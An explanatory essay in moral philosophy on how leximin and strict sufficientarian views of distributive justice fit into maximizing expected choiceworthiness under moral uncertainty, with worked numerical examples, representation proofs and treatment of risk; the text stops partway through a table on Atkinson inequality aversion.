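# Leximin and strict sufficientarianism under expected choiceworthiness

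## What do leximin, strict sufficientarianism and expected choiceworthiness each say?

Leximin and strict sufficientarianism are views in distributive ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how wellbeing should be distributed among people. Leximin gives absolute priority to the worst-off person, so any gain to that person, however small, outweighs any loss to people who are better off. Strict sufficientarianism gives absolute priority to everyone below a threshold of wellbeing that counts as enough. Both views conflict with utilitarianism, on which the best option is the one with the most total wellbeing.

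Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is a different sort of rule, for people who don't know which moral theory is true. They work out how strong the reasons for each option are on each theory, average the results, weighting each theory by their confidence in it, and pick the option with the highest average. This requires numbers, and it is hard to see which numbers to use for a theory that gives anyone absolute priority. Even someone who thinks leximin is probably false has this problem, because they still have to include it in the average if they give it even a small chance of being true.

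### Leximin

Leximin grew out of a debate about economic inequality. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999; first edition 1971) defends a "difference principle" for the main institutions of society, under which the better prospects of people at the top are just only if they are part of a scheme that improves the prospects of the least advantaged. For instance, entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled workers only if lowering the entrepreneurs' prospects would make the workers even worse off.

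This leaves open cases where a change would help people in the middle but make no difference to the worst off. For these, Rawls stated a "lexical difference principle", citing the economist Amartya Sen in a footnote. Under this principle, we first maximize the welfare of the worst off. If they do equally well either way, we maximize the welfare of the second worst off, and so on up to the best off. Rawls then put the principle aside because he thought that whenever a change brings large benefits to the better off, there will be some way to help the worse off too, so the tie-breaks would hardly ever matter in practice.

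Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, used the name leximin for the same rule applied to wellbeing, whereas Rawls had in mind an index of "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income. Leximin first compares the lowest wellbeing level in each of two options, and the option with the higher level is better. If those levels are equal, it compares the second lowest, and so on until two levels differ. If none do, the options are equally good. The rule compares positions, so the worst-off person in one option need not be the worst-off person in the other.

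Leximin is not quite Rawls's view, though people often call it Rawlsian. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006) point out in *Who are the least advantaged?* that Rawls wanted to give priority to the total or average benefits of a least advantaged group that includes more than the very worst off.

The following table illustrates the rule with an artificial example, showing three people's wellbeing under four policies. The last two columns use a threshold of 10 and matter only for sufficientarianism.

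| Policy | Wellbeing of the three people | Total | Total shortfall below 10 | People below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 40, 40 | 82 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 3, 12, 12 | 27 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 3, 9, 45 | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| D | 1, 9, 9 | 19 | 11 | 3 |

A utilitarian ranks by total and gets A, C, B, D. The leximin ranking is B, C, A, D. B and C rank above A because their worst-off person is at 3 and A's is at 2. B ranks above C because their lowest levels tie and B's second-lowest level is 12, while C's is 9. D ranks last because its worst-off person is at the lowest level of all.

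Moving from A to B raises one person by one unit and lowers each of the other two by 28 units. Under leximin this is an improvement, and it would still be one if the other two lost 28 million units each, or if a million people were in their place. Sen objected to both features, which he called indifference to "how much" questions and to "how many" questions.

Part of leximin's appeal is that its premises look much milder than it does. Sen notes that it follows from four conditions. The first concerns equality: if a, b, c and d are wellbeing levels from highest to lowest, a pair of people at b and c is at least as good as a pair at a and d. Someone who cares about equality might well accept this, since the gap between b and c is smaller. The second is that an option is at least as good as another if everyone does at least as well in it, or would do after people swap places. The third is that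 the ranking covers every possible distribution, and the fourth is that how two options compare depends only on the wellbeing in those two. Leximin's strength comes mainly from the equality condition, which ignores the sizes of the gaps. It ranks levels of 3 and 2 at least as high as 10 and 1, just as it ranks them at least as high as 4 and 1.

The result is also hard to soften. Sen proved that leximin for conflicts between exactly two people, with everyone else unaffected, entails leximin for everyone, given the same conditions about covering every distribution and looking only at the two options. So one can't keep leximin just for those two-person conflicts and let numbers count elsewhere.

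The moderate alternative is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, though only finitely more. A simple version adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing. Raising someone from 2 to 3 then adds about 0.32, while raising someone from 12 to 40 adds about 2.86. The unit at the bottom counts roughly three times as much as an average unit in the higher range, but this prioritarian still prefers A to B. A steeper weighting could reverse that preference. No prioritarian, however, accepts that the unit at the bottom outweighs every competing benefit, however large.

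### Strict sufficientarianism

Sufficientarianism began as a criticism of equality in 1987, when the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that each person has enough, and that once everyone does, it doesn't matter morally whether some have more than others. *Enough is too much* (Knight 2021) calls this the doctrine of sufficiency and distinguishes it from the view most sufficientarians now hold, that providing enough, or as close to enough as possible, has lexical priority over other distributive goals. Lexical priority works like alphabetical order, where second letters matter only between words that share a first letter. A theory that ranks considerations this way is a lexical theory, and each consideration in the ranking is a tier.

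Frankfurt had combined two claims that Paula Casal later separated. Her "positive thesis" is that it is important for people to live above the threshold. Her "negative thesis" is that once they do, principles favouring equality or the worse off have no further role. One can accept the first without the second, and Knight takes the first to be the core of the view. In 2003, Roger Crisp gave "absolute priority" to people below the threshold at which compassion begins to apply, and Robert Huseby took a similar line in 2010. "Strict" refers only to this absolute priority, so a strict sufficientarian may still care a good deal about benefits above the threshold, provided they never outweigh benefits below it.

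When some people will fall below the threshold whatever happens, the headcount view aims to have as few of them as possible. In *Haves and Have-Nots*, Chambers and Ye (2023) define this view formally by saying that one allocation is at least as good as another exactly when at least as many people have enough under the first. They also point out that the headcount view is equivalent to leximin applied to scores of 1 for each person who has enough and 0 for each person who doesn't.

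On the pure headcount view, A and B are equally good because each leaves one person below 10. A natural tiebreaker is total wellbeing above the threshold, though using it means dropping the negative thesis. A has 60 units above the threshold and B has 4, so the ranking becomes A, B, C, D.

Under policy D, three people are at 1, 9 and 9. On the headcount view, raising one of the 9s to 10 is better than raising the person at 1 to 8, because only the first change gives anyone enough. Critics call this inverted priority, and Knight includes the phrase "as close to enough as is possible" to avoid it.

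The shortfall view avoids it too. It ranks outcomes by the total distance below the threshold, and a smaller total is better. The person at 1 is 9 short and a person at 9 is 1 short, so the big gain at the bottom reduces the total by much more than any gain to a person at 9 could. In the example, B has the smallest shortfall, 7, while A and C tie at 8. The same tie-break puts A ahead of C, because A has 60 units above the threshold and C has 35. The ranking is therefore B, A, C, D.

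A and C tie only if all units of shortfall count equally. Crisp and Huseby would not count them equally, since they favour prioritarianism below the threshold. It is then worse for one person to be 8 short than for two people to be 7 and 1 short, so C moves ahead of A and the order becomes B, C, A, D, the same as leximin's. Strict sufficientarians can therefore disagree about quite a lot even when they share a threshold.

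| View | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A, C, B, D |
| Leximin | B, C, A, D |
| Shortfall view | B, A, C, D |
| Headcount view | A, B, C, D |

All the views rank D worst, but leximin and the shortfall view rank A and B in the opposite order from utilitarianism and the headcount view.

### Expected choiceworthiness

Now suppose that whoever picks the policy isn't sure which of these views is right. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, describe the situation with two notions. A credence is a degree of belief in a theory, a number between 0 and 1. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option, according to a given theory. With credences p₁, p₂ and so on, and choiceworthiness functions CW₁, CW₂ and so on, the expected choiceworthiness of an option X is

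EC(X) = p₁ × CW₁(X) + p₂ × CW₂(X) + …

and MEC is the rule of choosing an option for which this sum is highest.

The formula is modelled on expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under factual uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates it with a doctor who has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. The first will nearly cure the patient. Of the other two, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and the doctor can't tell which is which. If the near-cure has a utility of 90, the perfect cure 100 and death −100, then the first drug has an expected utility of 90 and each of the others has 0. The doctor should therefore prescribe the first drug, even though it is certain not to be the best one.

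MacAskill and Ord (2018) describe a moral version of this case in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*. A doctor can give a drug to a human patient, who will then have a welfare of 50, or to a chimpanzee, who will have 100, or she can split it so that each has 49. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it doesn't count at all. Giving the whole drug to either patient has an expected choiceworthiness of 50. Splitting it scores 49 if chimpanzee welfare doesn't count and 98 if it does, an average of 73.5. Splitting seems sensible even though both theories rank it slightly below their best option.

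Their main argument for MEC generalizes from such pairs. People are uncertain about all kinds of propositions, including biological ones, historical ones and necessary truths of mathematics, and nobody thinks that each kind needs its own decision theory. The thousandth digit of π, for example, isn't a matter of chance, but someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7. They should therefore be willing to pay $1 for a bet that pays $10 if it is. So even if moral truths are necessary, that is no reason to treat uncertainty about them differently.

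Suppose Sophie is sure that she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience, a factual question, or about what it takes to be a person, a moral one. If she needed a different rule for each kind of doubt, she might have to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she had before she could decide whether to eat chicken. MacAskill and Ord rightly find that bizarre.

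Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject expected choiceworthiness. They hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and the person's evidence about the facts, not on doubts about those principles. Weatherson objects that acting on such doubts shows a fetish for rightness as such rather than concern for the things that matter. Their view seems hard to follow in practice, since nobody can look up which principles are true.

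MacAskill and Ord themselves state a more pressing limit. Their argument for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike applies only when the theories supply comparable quantities. If they don't, expected choiceworthiness is undefined. The analogy with factual uncertainty gives a reason to average these quantities if they exist, but no reason to think that they do.

### The numbers that MEC needs

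Theories differ in how much information they supply. An ordinal theory ranks options without indicating how much better one is than another, so any numbers in the right order represent it equally well, whether 1, 2, 3 or 1, 2, 500. On an interval-scale theory, ratios of differences also have meaning, so the step from D to B can be twice as big as the step from B to A. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are with degrees Celsius and Fahrenheit. MacAskill and colleagues write that if CW represents such a theory, then so does k × CW + c, for any positive k and any c.

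The choice of zero point for a theory's scores doesn't affect how MEC ranks options. Adding 1,000 to every option's score on one theory raises every option's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The choice of unit can change the ranking, because multiplying one theory's scores by 1,000 gives that theory a thousand times the influence. MEC therefore requires both interval scales and a common unit, meaning some fact about how the size of a difference on one theory compares with the size of a difference on another.

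Comparing utilitarianism with a softened sufficientarianism shows how much depends on the choice of unit. The softened view, which Knight calls weighted, gives people below the threshold priority but not lexical priority. In this example, each unit of wellbeing below the threshold of 10 counts 100 times as much as a unit above it. If a unit above the threshold counts for 1, the policies score as follows.

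| Policy | Utilitarianism | Weighted sufficientarianism | Average with credences 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 2,260 | 953.2 |
| B | 27 | 2,304 | 937.8 |
| C | 57 | 2,235 | 928.2 |
| D | 19 | 1,900 | 771.4 |

A scores 55 more than B on utilitarianism and 44 less on the weighted view. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in the weighted view, A has the higher expected choiceworthiness, and this holds until the credence in the weighted view reaches five ninths, about 0.56.

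But this assumed that a unit *above* the threshold matters equally on both theories. Suppose instead that a unit *below* it matters equally on both. All the weighted view's scores then shrink by a factor of 100, B's lead falls from 44 to 0.44, and B wins only if the credence in the weighted view is above 0.99. Each theory still ranks the policies as before. Only the exchange rate between the theories has changed, and the rankings don't determine it.

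The position is worse for leximin, and it helps to separate the scale of how well off people are from the scale of how choiceworthy options are. Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, showed that utilitarians and followers of leximin need different information even about wellbeing. Utilitarians have to compare people's gains and losses but not their levels of wellbeing, while followers of leximin need to know only who is worse off than whom. If we compress the top of the wellbeing scale in the running example so that 40 becomes 13 and 45 becomes 14, the leximin ranking stays the same, but the totals become 28, 27, 26 and 19, and utilitarians now put B above C.

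Leximin ranks the policies B, C, A, D, but it doesn't define how much better B is than A, even if everyone's wellbeing is measured perfectly. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism and 0.1 in leximin could represent that ranking as 4, 3, 2, 1. B's lead over A is then 2, or 0.2 after weighting by credence, and utilitarianism's 55 units in favour of A, or 49.5 after weighting, easily outweigh it. They could just as correctly use 1,000, 200, 100, 0. B's lead over A is then 900, or 90 after weighting, which outweighs the 49.5, and B has the highest average of the four policies.

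Better numbers are hard to pick because no finite exchange rate captures the idea that any gain at the bottom outweighs every gain higher up. Enormous numbers come closer, but they risk swamping, where a theory that someone barely believes determines the decision. A voting method avoids such numbers but discards utilitarian information about the size of the stakes. The Borda rule, for example, scores an option by how many others each theory ranks below it. Someone with a credence of 0.1 or 0.01 in leximin still has to decide how much weight to give it when choosing between A and B, with one unit for the worst-off person against 56 units for the other two.

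## Why do these theories not fit an ordinary scale?

MEC requires a measure of how much better B is than A according to leximin, but leximin doesn't provide one, for three reasons. First, the leximin ranking doesn't depend on the sizes of people's gains and losses, so it gives no basis for calling one improvement bigger than another. Second, if wellbeing can vary continuously, no way of giving each option a single number reproduces the leximin ranking. Third, when options involve risk, the obvious ways of extending leximin violate an axiom of expected utility theory. Some versions of strict sufficientarianism also have these problems, but the simplest versions have none of them.

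### Levels without units

As Sen showed, utilitarianism compares people's gains and losses in wellbeing, while leximin compares their levels of wellbeing. Economists test which comparisons a theory uses by changing the numbers that represent everyone's wellbeing and checking whether the theory's ranking stays the same.

Suppose we replace every wellbeing figure u with φ(u), where φ is a strictly increasing function that is the same for everyone, such as squaring when all the figures are positive. This preserves who is better off than whom but changes the sizes of the gaps, so leximin rankings always stay the same, while utilitarian rankings often change. Suppose instead that we add a different constant to each person's figures. This preserves the sizes of gains and losses but can change who is better off than whom, so the utilitarian ranking stays the same, while the leximin ranking may change.

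In the running example, the worst-off person is at 1 under D, 2 under A and 3 under B, so the step from D to A looks as big as the step from A to B. Squaring the figures gives 1, 4 and 9, which makes the step from A to B bigger. Taking square roots gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, which makes it smaller. Leximin ranks the policies the same way on all three scales and gives no reason to prefer one of them.

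d’Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, showed that the whole disagreement between utilitarianism and leximin can come from this difference in information. They start from three conditions that both theories meet. Under strong Pareto, an option is better than another if someone does better in it and nobody does worse. Under anonymity, it makes no difference who is at which level. Under independence, the comparison of two options depends only on people's wellbeing in those two. They then prove that utilitarianism is the only rule that meets all three and uses only comparisons of gains.

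Piacquadio (2017), in *Distributive Justice and Economic Inequality*, gives a short proof of a similar result. Suppose two people are at 1 and 5 in one option and both at 3 in another. Subtracting 1 from the first person's figures and 3 from the second person's turns the options into (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are equally good by anonymity. If only gains matter, the subtraction doesn't change the ranking, so (1, 5) and (3, 3) are equally good too. Repeating this step gives the same result for any two options with equal totals, and Pareto settles the cases where the totals differ.

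Now suppose that only levels matter. Take a conflict between two people, i and j, where i is worse off than j in both options. Option x is better for i and option y is better for j, so from lowest to highest the levels are yᵢ, xᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ. An increasing relabelling can turn any four levels in this order into any other four, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 2, 3 and four million. So a rule that depends only on levels must resolve all these conflicts the same way. They can't all be ties, because then raising yⱼ would make y no better, which violates strong Pareto. The rule must therefore always favour the worse-off person or always favour the better-off one. d’Aspremont and Gevers add a condition that people who are unaffected by the choice shouldn't influence it, and they exclude the rule that gives absolute priority to the best off, which leaves only leximin.

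Leximin's indifference to the sizes of gains is not a moral premise in this argument. It comes from refusing to use any information about sizes. But there is also a moral route to leximin, which works even if that information is available. It uses a version of the equality condition from Sen's derivation of leximin. Economists call it Hammond equity, after Peter Hammond. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, states it for two distributions u and v that differ only for persons i and j:

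if vᵢ > uᵢ ≥ uⱼ > vⱼ, then u is at least as good as v.

In words, it is never bad to narrow the gap between two people by making the worse-off person better off and the better-off person worse off. d'Aspremont and Gevers use a strict version they call "extremist equity", on which x is better than y whenever yᵢ < xᵢ < xⱼ < yⱼ and everyone else is equally well off in both. They use an argument of Hammond's to prove that leximin is the only rule that satisfies extremist equity, strong Pareto, anonymity and independence.

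The condition mentions only two people, but it implies that the number of people who lose makes no difference under leximin. In A, the three people have (2, 40, 40). If we raise the worst-off person from 2 to 2.5 and lower one of the others from 40 to 12, the change is an improvement by extremist equity. It is another improvement if we then raise the worst-off person from 2.5 to 3 and lower the last person from 40 to 12. The result is B, which is (3, 12, 12), so B is better than A. If a million people stood to lose, we could divide the worst-off person's one-unit gain into a million steps and lower one other person at each step.

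The step from two-person conflicts to conflicts among any number of people can be made for leximin and also for two standards of equity that the philosopher Patrick Suppes proposed. In *Equity in Two Person Situations*, Hammond (1979) found that a rule that meets one of these standards whenever only two people are affected must also meet it when more are affected, provided the rule obeys independence and people can have any pattern of wellbeing.

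For someone using MEC, the moral route is probably the relevant one. Anyone who gives utilitarianism some credence already assumes that gains can be compared between people, since utilitarian totals would otherwise be meaningless. So units for comparing gains are available, but leximin ranks outcomes without using them.

They could still try to use the units and score each option by the level of its worst-off person. B then beats A by 1, but B and C come out equal because the worst-off person is at 3 in both. This score therefore represents maximin, which ranks options only by the level of the worst off, rather than leximin. Leximin puts B above C, so its score must also reflect the second-lowest level, without ever letting it outweigh the lowest.

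### Why one number isn't enough

If wellbeing can take any real value, no score can do this. The proof needs only two people. Suppose, for contradiction, that a function W gives every distribution a real number, with higher numbers for better distributions.

1. Put one person at a level a between 0 and 1, and the other at either 2 or 3. The lowest levels tie, so leximin ranks (a, 3) above (a, 2), and W(a, 3) is greater than W(a, 2). Between these two numbers there is an interval on the number line.
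2. Take a slightly lower level b. Leximin ranks (a, 2) above (b, 3), however close b is to a. The whole interval for a therefore lies above the whole interval for b, so intervals for different levels never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals don't overlap, each contains a different one. But there are uncountably many levels between 0 and 1 and only countably many fractions, so there aren't enough fractions to go round.

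So no such W exists. The same proof works for more than two people if everyone else is at 4. It doesn't assume that W is continuous, so it also rules out a W with jumps.

In *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) use the same argument against sufficientarian views on which people above the threshold matter only as a tie-break. They place one person at various levels just below the threshold and everyone else at one of two levels above it.

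Tiny changes in wellbeing can also reverse leximin's ranking. Sakamoto illustrates this with (1, 2) and (1, 3). By strong Pareto, (1, 3) is better. But if the first person in (1, 2) were any better off, say at 1.000001, leximin would rank (1.000001, 2) above (1, 3). It would do so even if the second person in (1, 3) were at 3,000 instead of 3. This is a serious drawback in practice, since nobody can measure wellbeing that precisely. Maximin avoids this problem, but only by violating strong Pareto, because it ranks (1, 2) and (1, 3) as equally good.

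### Whole-number levels

The proof needs a continuum of levels. If wellbeing comes in whole-number steps, there is a score that works. For n people with levels u₁ to uₙ, it is

W(u) = −[(n + 1)^(−u₁) + (n + 1)^(−u₂) + … + (n + 1)^(−uₙ)].

Each person adds a penalty that shrinks by a factor of n + 1 with each level up. Ranking options by smallest total penalty gives the leximin ranking. When two options are compared from the lowest level up, tied levels add equal penalties, which cancel. At the first position where the options differ, the person in the worse option is at some level m and adds a penalty of (n + 1)^(−m). In the better option, everyone who remains is at level m + 1 or higher. There are at most n of them, so together they add at most n/(n + 1) of that penalty. The better option therefore always has the smaller total.

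With three people, the formula uses powers of 4. Any larger base gives the same ranking, so the table also shows base 10.

| Policy | Score with base 4 | Score with base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| B | −0.015625119 | −0.001000000002 |
| C | −0.015628815 | −0.001000001 |
| A | −0.0625 | −0.01 |
| D | −0.250007629 | −0.100000002 |

So leximin doesn't have to involve infinite values, at least when there are finitely many people and wellbeing comes in steps. But the scores don't measure how much better one policy is than another. B's lead over A is about 12,700 times its lead over C with base 4, and about 9 million times with base 10. Recording the same wellbeing levels in tenths, so that 3 becomes 30 and 12 becomes 120, raises the base-4 figure to about 10⁴².

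Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, defend using finitely many levels of wellbeing. They admit that the assumption is strong but think it suits anyone who wants to apply sufficientarianism in practice. They also dismiss an argument by Susumu Cato and Hun Chung against sufficientarian rankings that jump at the threshold, because every ranking on a finite set of levels is continuous in the technical sense. This is mathematically correct, but much of what makes the jumps seem objectionable remains, because one step for the worst-off person can still outweigh any number of steps for everyone else. It also doesn't help with risk, since probabilities can vary continuously even when wellbeing can't.

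### Leximin under risk

Preferences about risk might provide the missing scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if someone's preferences between lotteries obey a few axioms, that person maximizes the expected value of some utility function. The preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, so it is an interval scale. If followers of leximin ranked lotteries in this way, we could measure how much better B is than C by asking how large a risk of A they would accept to get B instead of C.

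One of the axioms is continuity, which here concerns probabilities, not levels of wellbeing. If X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, continuity requires that some lottery between X and Z is better than Y, even though it carries a nonzero chance of Z. Most people accept something like this when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper, taking a small risk of death for a small benefit.

To test leximin against the axiom, we have to extend it to lotteries. One way is to sort the wellbeing levels in each possible outcome, then compare lotteries by their expected lowest level, or if those are equal, by their expected second-lowest level, and so on. Leximin ranks B above C and C above A. If a lottery gives A with probability q and B otherwise, its expected lowest level is 2q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − q. The lowest level in C is 3, so leximin ranks C above the lottery whenever q is above zero.

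C still beats the lottery even if q is one in a billion. The lottery would then almost certainly put the second-worst-off person at 12 instead of 9, with only a one-in-a-billion chance of putting the worst-off person at 2 instead of 3. B wins only when q is exactly zero, so continuity fails and no ordinary utility function fits.

If levels are whole numbers, we could instead take the expected value of the score from the last table. This satisfies continuity and still ranks all certain outcomes as leximin does. With base 4, the lottery beats C when the chance of A is below about 1 in 12,700, and with base 10 when it is below about 1 in 9 million. But avoiding a small enough risk to the worst off no longer takes priority over benefiting others, and followers of leximin have no reason to choose one cut-off over the other.

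Another way to extend leximin is to calculate each person's expected wellbeing first and then apply leximin to the results. This can give a different ranking from the method that sorts the levels first. Suppose a coin toss decides between (0, 10) and (10, 0), and the alternative is (4, 4) for certain. Each person's expected wellbeing from the toss is 5, so calculating expectations first ranks the toss higher. But one person ends up at 0 whichever way the coin lands, so the expected lowest level is 0, and sorting first ranks (4, 4) higher.

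Each verdict has a drawback. Choosing (4, 4) means rejecting a lottery that gives both people better prospects. Choosing the toss conflicts with expected utility theory in a new way. Leximin counts (0, 10) and (10, 0) as equally good, but this verdict implies that a toss between them is better than either. That is impossible on expected utility theory, because a lottery's value is an average of the values of its outcomes, and an average of two equal numbers can't exceed them. The second method also violates continuity. If the same person is worst off under A, B and C, that person's expected wellbeing from the lottery between B and A is again 3 − q.

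### Lists in place of numbers

We can give up continuity and keep the other axioms. Nakamura credits this idea to Hausner, who in 1954 gave the first lexical extension of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Each option gets an ordered list of utilities instead of a single utility. For lotteries, we take the expected value of each entry, compare the first entries, and move on to the second only if the first are equal. In the running example, C has the list (3, 9, 45), and the lottery between B and A has (3 − q, 12 + 28q, 12 + 28q).

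*A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* explains the tiers by sorting the steps between worse and better options into classes. All but one of Hausner's axioms are enough for this sorting. In *Lexicographic choice under uncertainty*, Blume et al. also assign each gamble a list of expected utilities. According to *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, a single number from a system that extends the real numbers can replace this list. B could then have the value 3 + 12ε + 12ε², where ε is positive but smaller than every positive fraction.

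The online essay *VNM expected utility theory* suggests keeping single numbers by having ordinary utility cover only preferences that are finitely comparable to the strongest ones in a given context. Indifference then means not caring enough to sacrifice any chance of something more important. For leximin, the single number would be the expected lowest level. B and C would have the same number, so it leaves out everything that separates leximin from maximin.

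The lists let leximin rank risky options consistently, but they require more information than leximin does. Suppose a lottery puts the worst-off person at 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the alternative puts them at 4 for sure. The averages are 5 and 4, so the lottery wins. If we replace all the figures by their square roots, the averages are about 1.58 and 2, and the sure option wins. Taking square roots doesn't change how leximin ranks outcomes when there is no risk. So followers of leximin who want to use expected values have to choose a unit for each tier, and leximin gives them no basis for the choice.

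The lists also don't fit the formula for MEC, which adds one number per theory. Utilitarianism gives B a score of 27 and leximin gives it the list (3, 12, 12). It isn't clear which entry the 27 should be added to, and the choice matters because any difference in the first entry outweighs all differences in the others.

### Which sufficientarian views are lexical?

Strict sufficientarianism also involves absolute priority, but a pure version of the shortfall view, on which benefits above the threshold don't matter even as a tie-break, fits an ordinary interval scale. The shortfalls under A, B, C and D are 8, 7, 8 and 11, so the step from D to A is three times the step from A to B. The scale also works for risky options. A lottery between B and D with a probability q of D has an expected shortfall of 7 + 4q, which is better than A's 8 as long as q is below a quarter.

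The pure headcount view works in the same way. The numbers of people below the threshold are 1, 1, 2 and 3, and a lottery between A and D beats C if the chance of D is below a half. Adler and colleagues confirm that ranking lotteries by the expected number of people with enough satisfies expected utility theory. Both pure views have only one tier, because benefits above the threshold count for nothing, so neither is a lexical theory. Using either view in MEC alongside utilitarianism still requires an exchange rate, but so does combining any two theories.

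The pure views achieve this simplicity by ignoring wellbeing above the threshold. They rank (10, 10, 10) and (1,000, 1,000, 1,000) as equally good, which violates strong Pareto. A tie-break based on wellbeing above the threshold solves this problem but creates a second tier. With the tie-break, the shortfall view ranks A above C, although both have a shortfall of 8. In a lottery between A and D, any positive chance q of D raises the expected shortfall to 8 + 3q, so C ranks above the lottery however small q is. Continuity therefore fails, as it did for leximin. Without the tie-break, A and C are equally good and this continuity failure does not arise.

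Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking of lotteries satisfies all three of strong Pareto, absolute priority below the threshold and expected utility theory. Prioritarians give up absolute priority. Sufficientarians who want a tie-break have to give up expected utility theory, though they can still apply it separately to wellbeing below the threshold and to wellbeing above it. Sufficientarians who keep expected utility theory have to weaken Pareto.

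Adler and colleagues show that only one family of sufficientarian views satisfies Pareto below the threshold, continuity in wellbeing, and some conditions on fairness and independence. These views minimize the expected sum of shortfalls and ignore everything above the threshold. They can give a unit of wellbeing more weight for a person at 1 than for a person at 9 by transforming wellbeing before adding up the shortfalls, and they still have a single tier. The trade-offs they make between people below the threshold help to fix their scale. Leximin has no such trade-offs to help fix its scale.

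The headcount view shows that discontinuity in wellbeing and the lack of a scale are separate faults, since it is discontinuous but still has a score. Raising someone from 9.99 to 10 counts for as much as raising them from 0 to 10, and raising them from 0 to 9.99 counts for nothing. Chambers and Ye trace this to an axiom called "sufficientarian judgment". If everyone starts with the same consumption and a change to Alice's makes society worse off, the axiom implies that no change to Bob's can compensate.

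This axiom allows at most two classes of wellbeing if people count symmetrically and independently. Suppose there were three: high, middle and low. Start with everyone in the middle and move Alice to low. By the axiom, moving Bob from middle to high now does no good. But if people count independently, it must do some good, since high is better than middle whatever happens to Alice. Chambers and Ye also consider a weaker axiom, on which helping Bob may do some good but can never fully make up for Alice's loss. Together with symmetry and independence, this weaker axiom leads to leximin for two people.

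A theory can ignore benefits above the threshold and still have tiers. Basili and colleagues discuss three measures: the share of people who have enough, the average gap below the threshold, and a "leximax" comparison of gaps. Leximax compares the biggest gap in each option, then the second biggest, and so on, and smaller gaps are better. The gaps are (8, 0, 0) under A, (7, 0, 0) under B, (7, 1, 0) under C and (9, 1, 1) under D, so the ranking is B, C, A, D. This is leximin with everyone above 10 treated as being at 10, and it has as many tiers as there are people.

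| View | Figures for A, B, C and D | Tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount, pure | 1; 1; 2; 3 | 1 |
| Headcount with tie-break | (1, 60); (1, 4); (2, 35); (3, 0) | 2 |
| Shortfall, pure | 8; 7; 8; 11 | 1 |
| Shortfall with tie-break | (8, 60); (7, 4); (8, 35); (11, 0) | 2 |
| Biggest gap first | (8, 0, 0); (7, 0, 0); (7, 1, 0); (9, 1, 1) | One per person |
| Leximin | (2, 40, 40); (3, 12, 12); (3, 9, 45); (1, 9, 9) | One per person |

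For the headcount and shortfall views, the first figure is better when it is lower and the tie-break is better when it is higher.

Theories can also have other numbers of tiers. Basili and colleagues mention sufficientarians, such as Yitzhak Benbaji, who propose several thresholds, with more priority for the lower ones. If that priority is absolute, every extra threshold can add a tier. Sakamoto describes a family of rules that runs from a single weighted sum to leximin. These rules divide the positions from worst off to best off into groups, add up wellbeing within each group with more weight on the lower positions, and compare the groups in order. For example, we could group the two worst-off positions and give the lowest one triple weight. A's first figure is then 3 × 2 + 40, or 46, while B's is 21, C's is 18 and D's is 12. A now comes first, so even a view that gives the two worst-off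 positions absolute priority over the top one can rank A above B, as utilitarianism does.

Sufficientarians also have to decide how to measure a shortfall when people face risks. Suppose someone has a 99% chance of being at 12 and a 1% chance of being at 0, and the threshold is 10. Their expected wellbeing is 11.88, so measured by expected wellbeing they have no shortfall. But their expected shortfall is 1% of 10, or 0.1. Adler and colleagues favour using expected shortfall, because the first measure gives no weight to terrible outcomes that are unlikely enough. However, if benefits above the threshold only break ties, using expected shortfall means that even a one-in-a-billion chance of falling short outweighs any benefit to people who have enough.

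A credence of, say, 0.1 in strict sufficientarianism isn't specific enough for MEC, because it could be a credence in the pure shortfall view or in the version with a tie-break. The two views agree whenever two options have different expected shortfalls, and someone who finds one plausible may never have considered the other. But the pure view needs only an exchange rate with utilitarianism to be included in the average, while the version with a tie-break has no single score to convert.

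## Can they be treated as limits of ever greater inequality aversion?

When wellbeing can take any real value, no single score represents leximin, but a sequence of scores can approximate it as closely as we like. Each score belongs to a prioritarian theory that gives the worse off more priority than the one before it. These theories have interval scales, so we could apply MEC to each in turn and treat leximin as their limit. We could treat strict sufficientarianism the same way, using theories that put more and more weight on shortfalls. The rankings converge in both cases, but the sizes of the stakes depend on a choice of unit that the rankings don't determine.

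### The Atkinson family

The usual sequence goes back to Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, who treated measuring inequality as formally the same problem as measuring risk. Applied to wellbeing, each theory in this family scores a distribution by

W(u) = [u₁^(1−r) + u₂^(1−r) + … + uₙ^(1−r)] / (1 − r),

where r is the degree of inequality aversion and everyone's wellbeing is above zero. At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the natural logarithms replaces it. At r = 0 the score is total wellbeing, which is utilitarianism. At r = 0.5 it gives the same ranking as adding up square roots.

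A small benefit to someone at level u has a weight of u^(−r). A small benefit to a person at 2 therefore has 20 times the weight of the same benefit to a person at 40 if r = 1, and 400 times if r = 2.

| Inequality aversion r | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.63 | A, C, B, D |
| About 1.63 to 1.83 | C, A, B, D |
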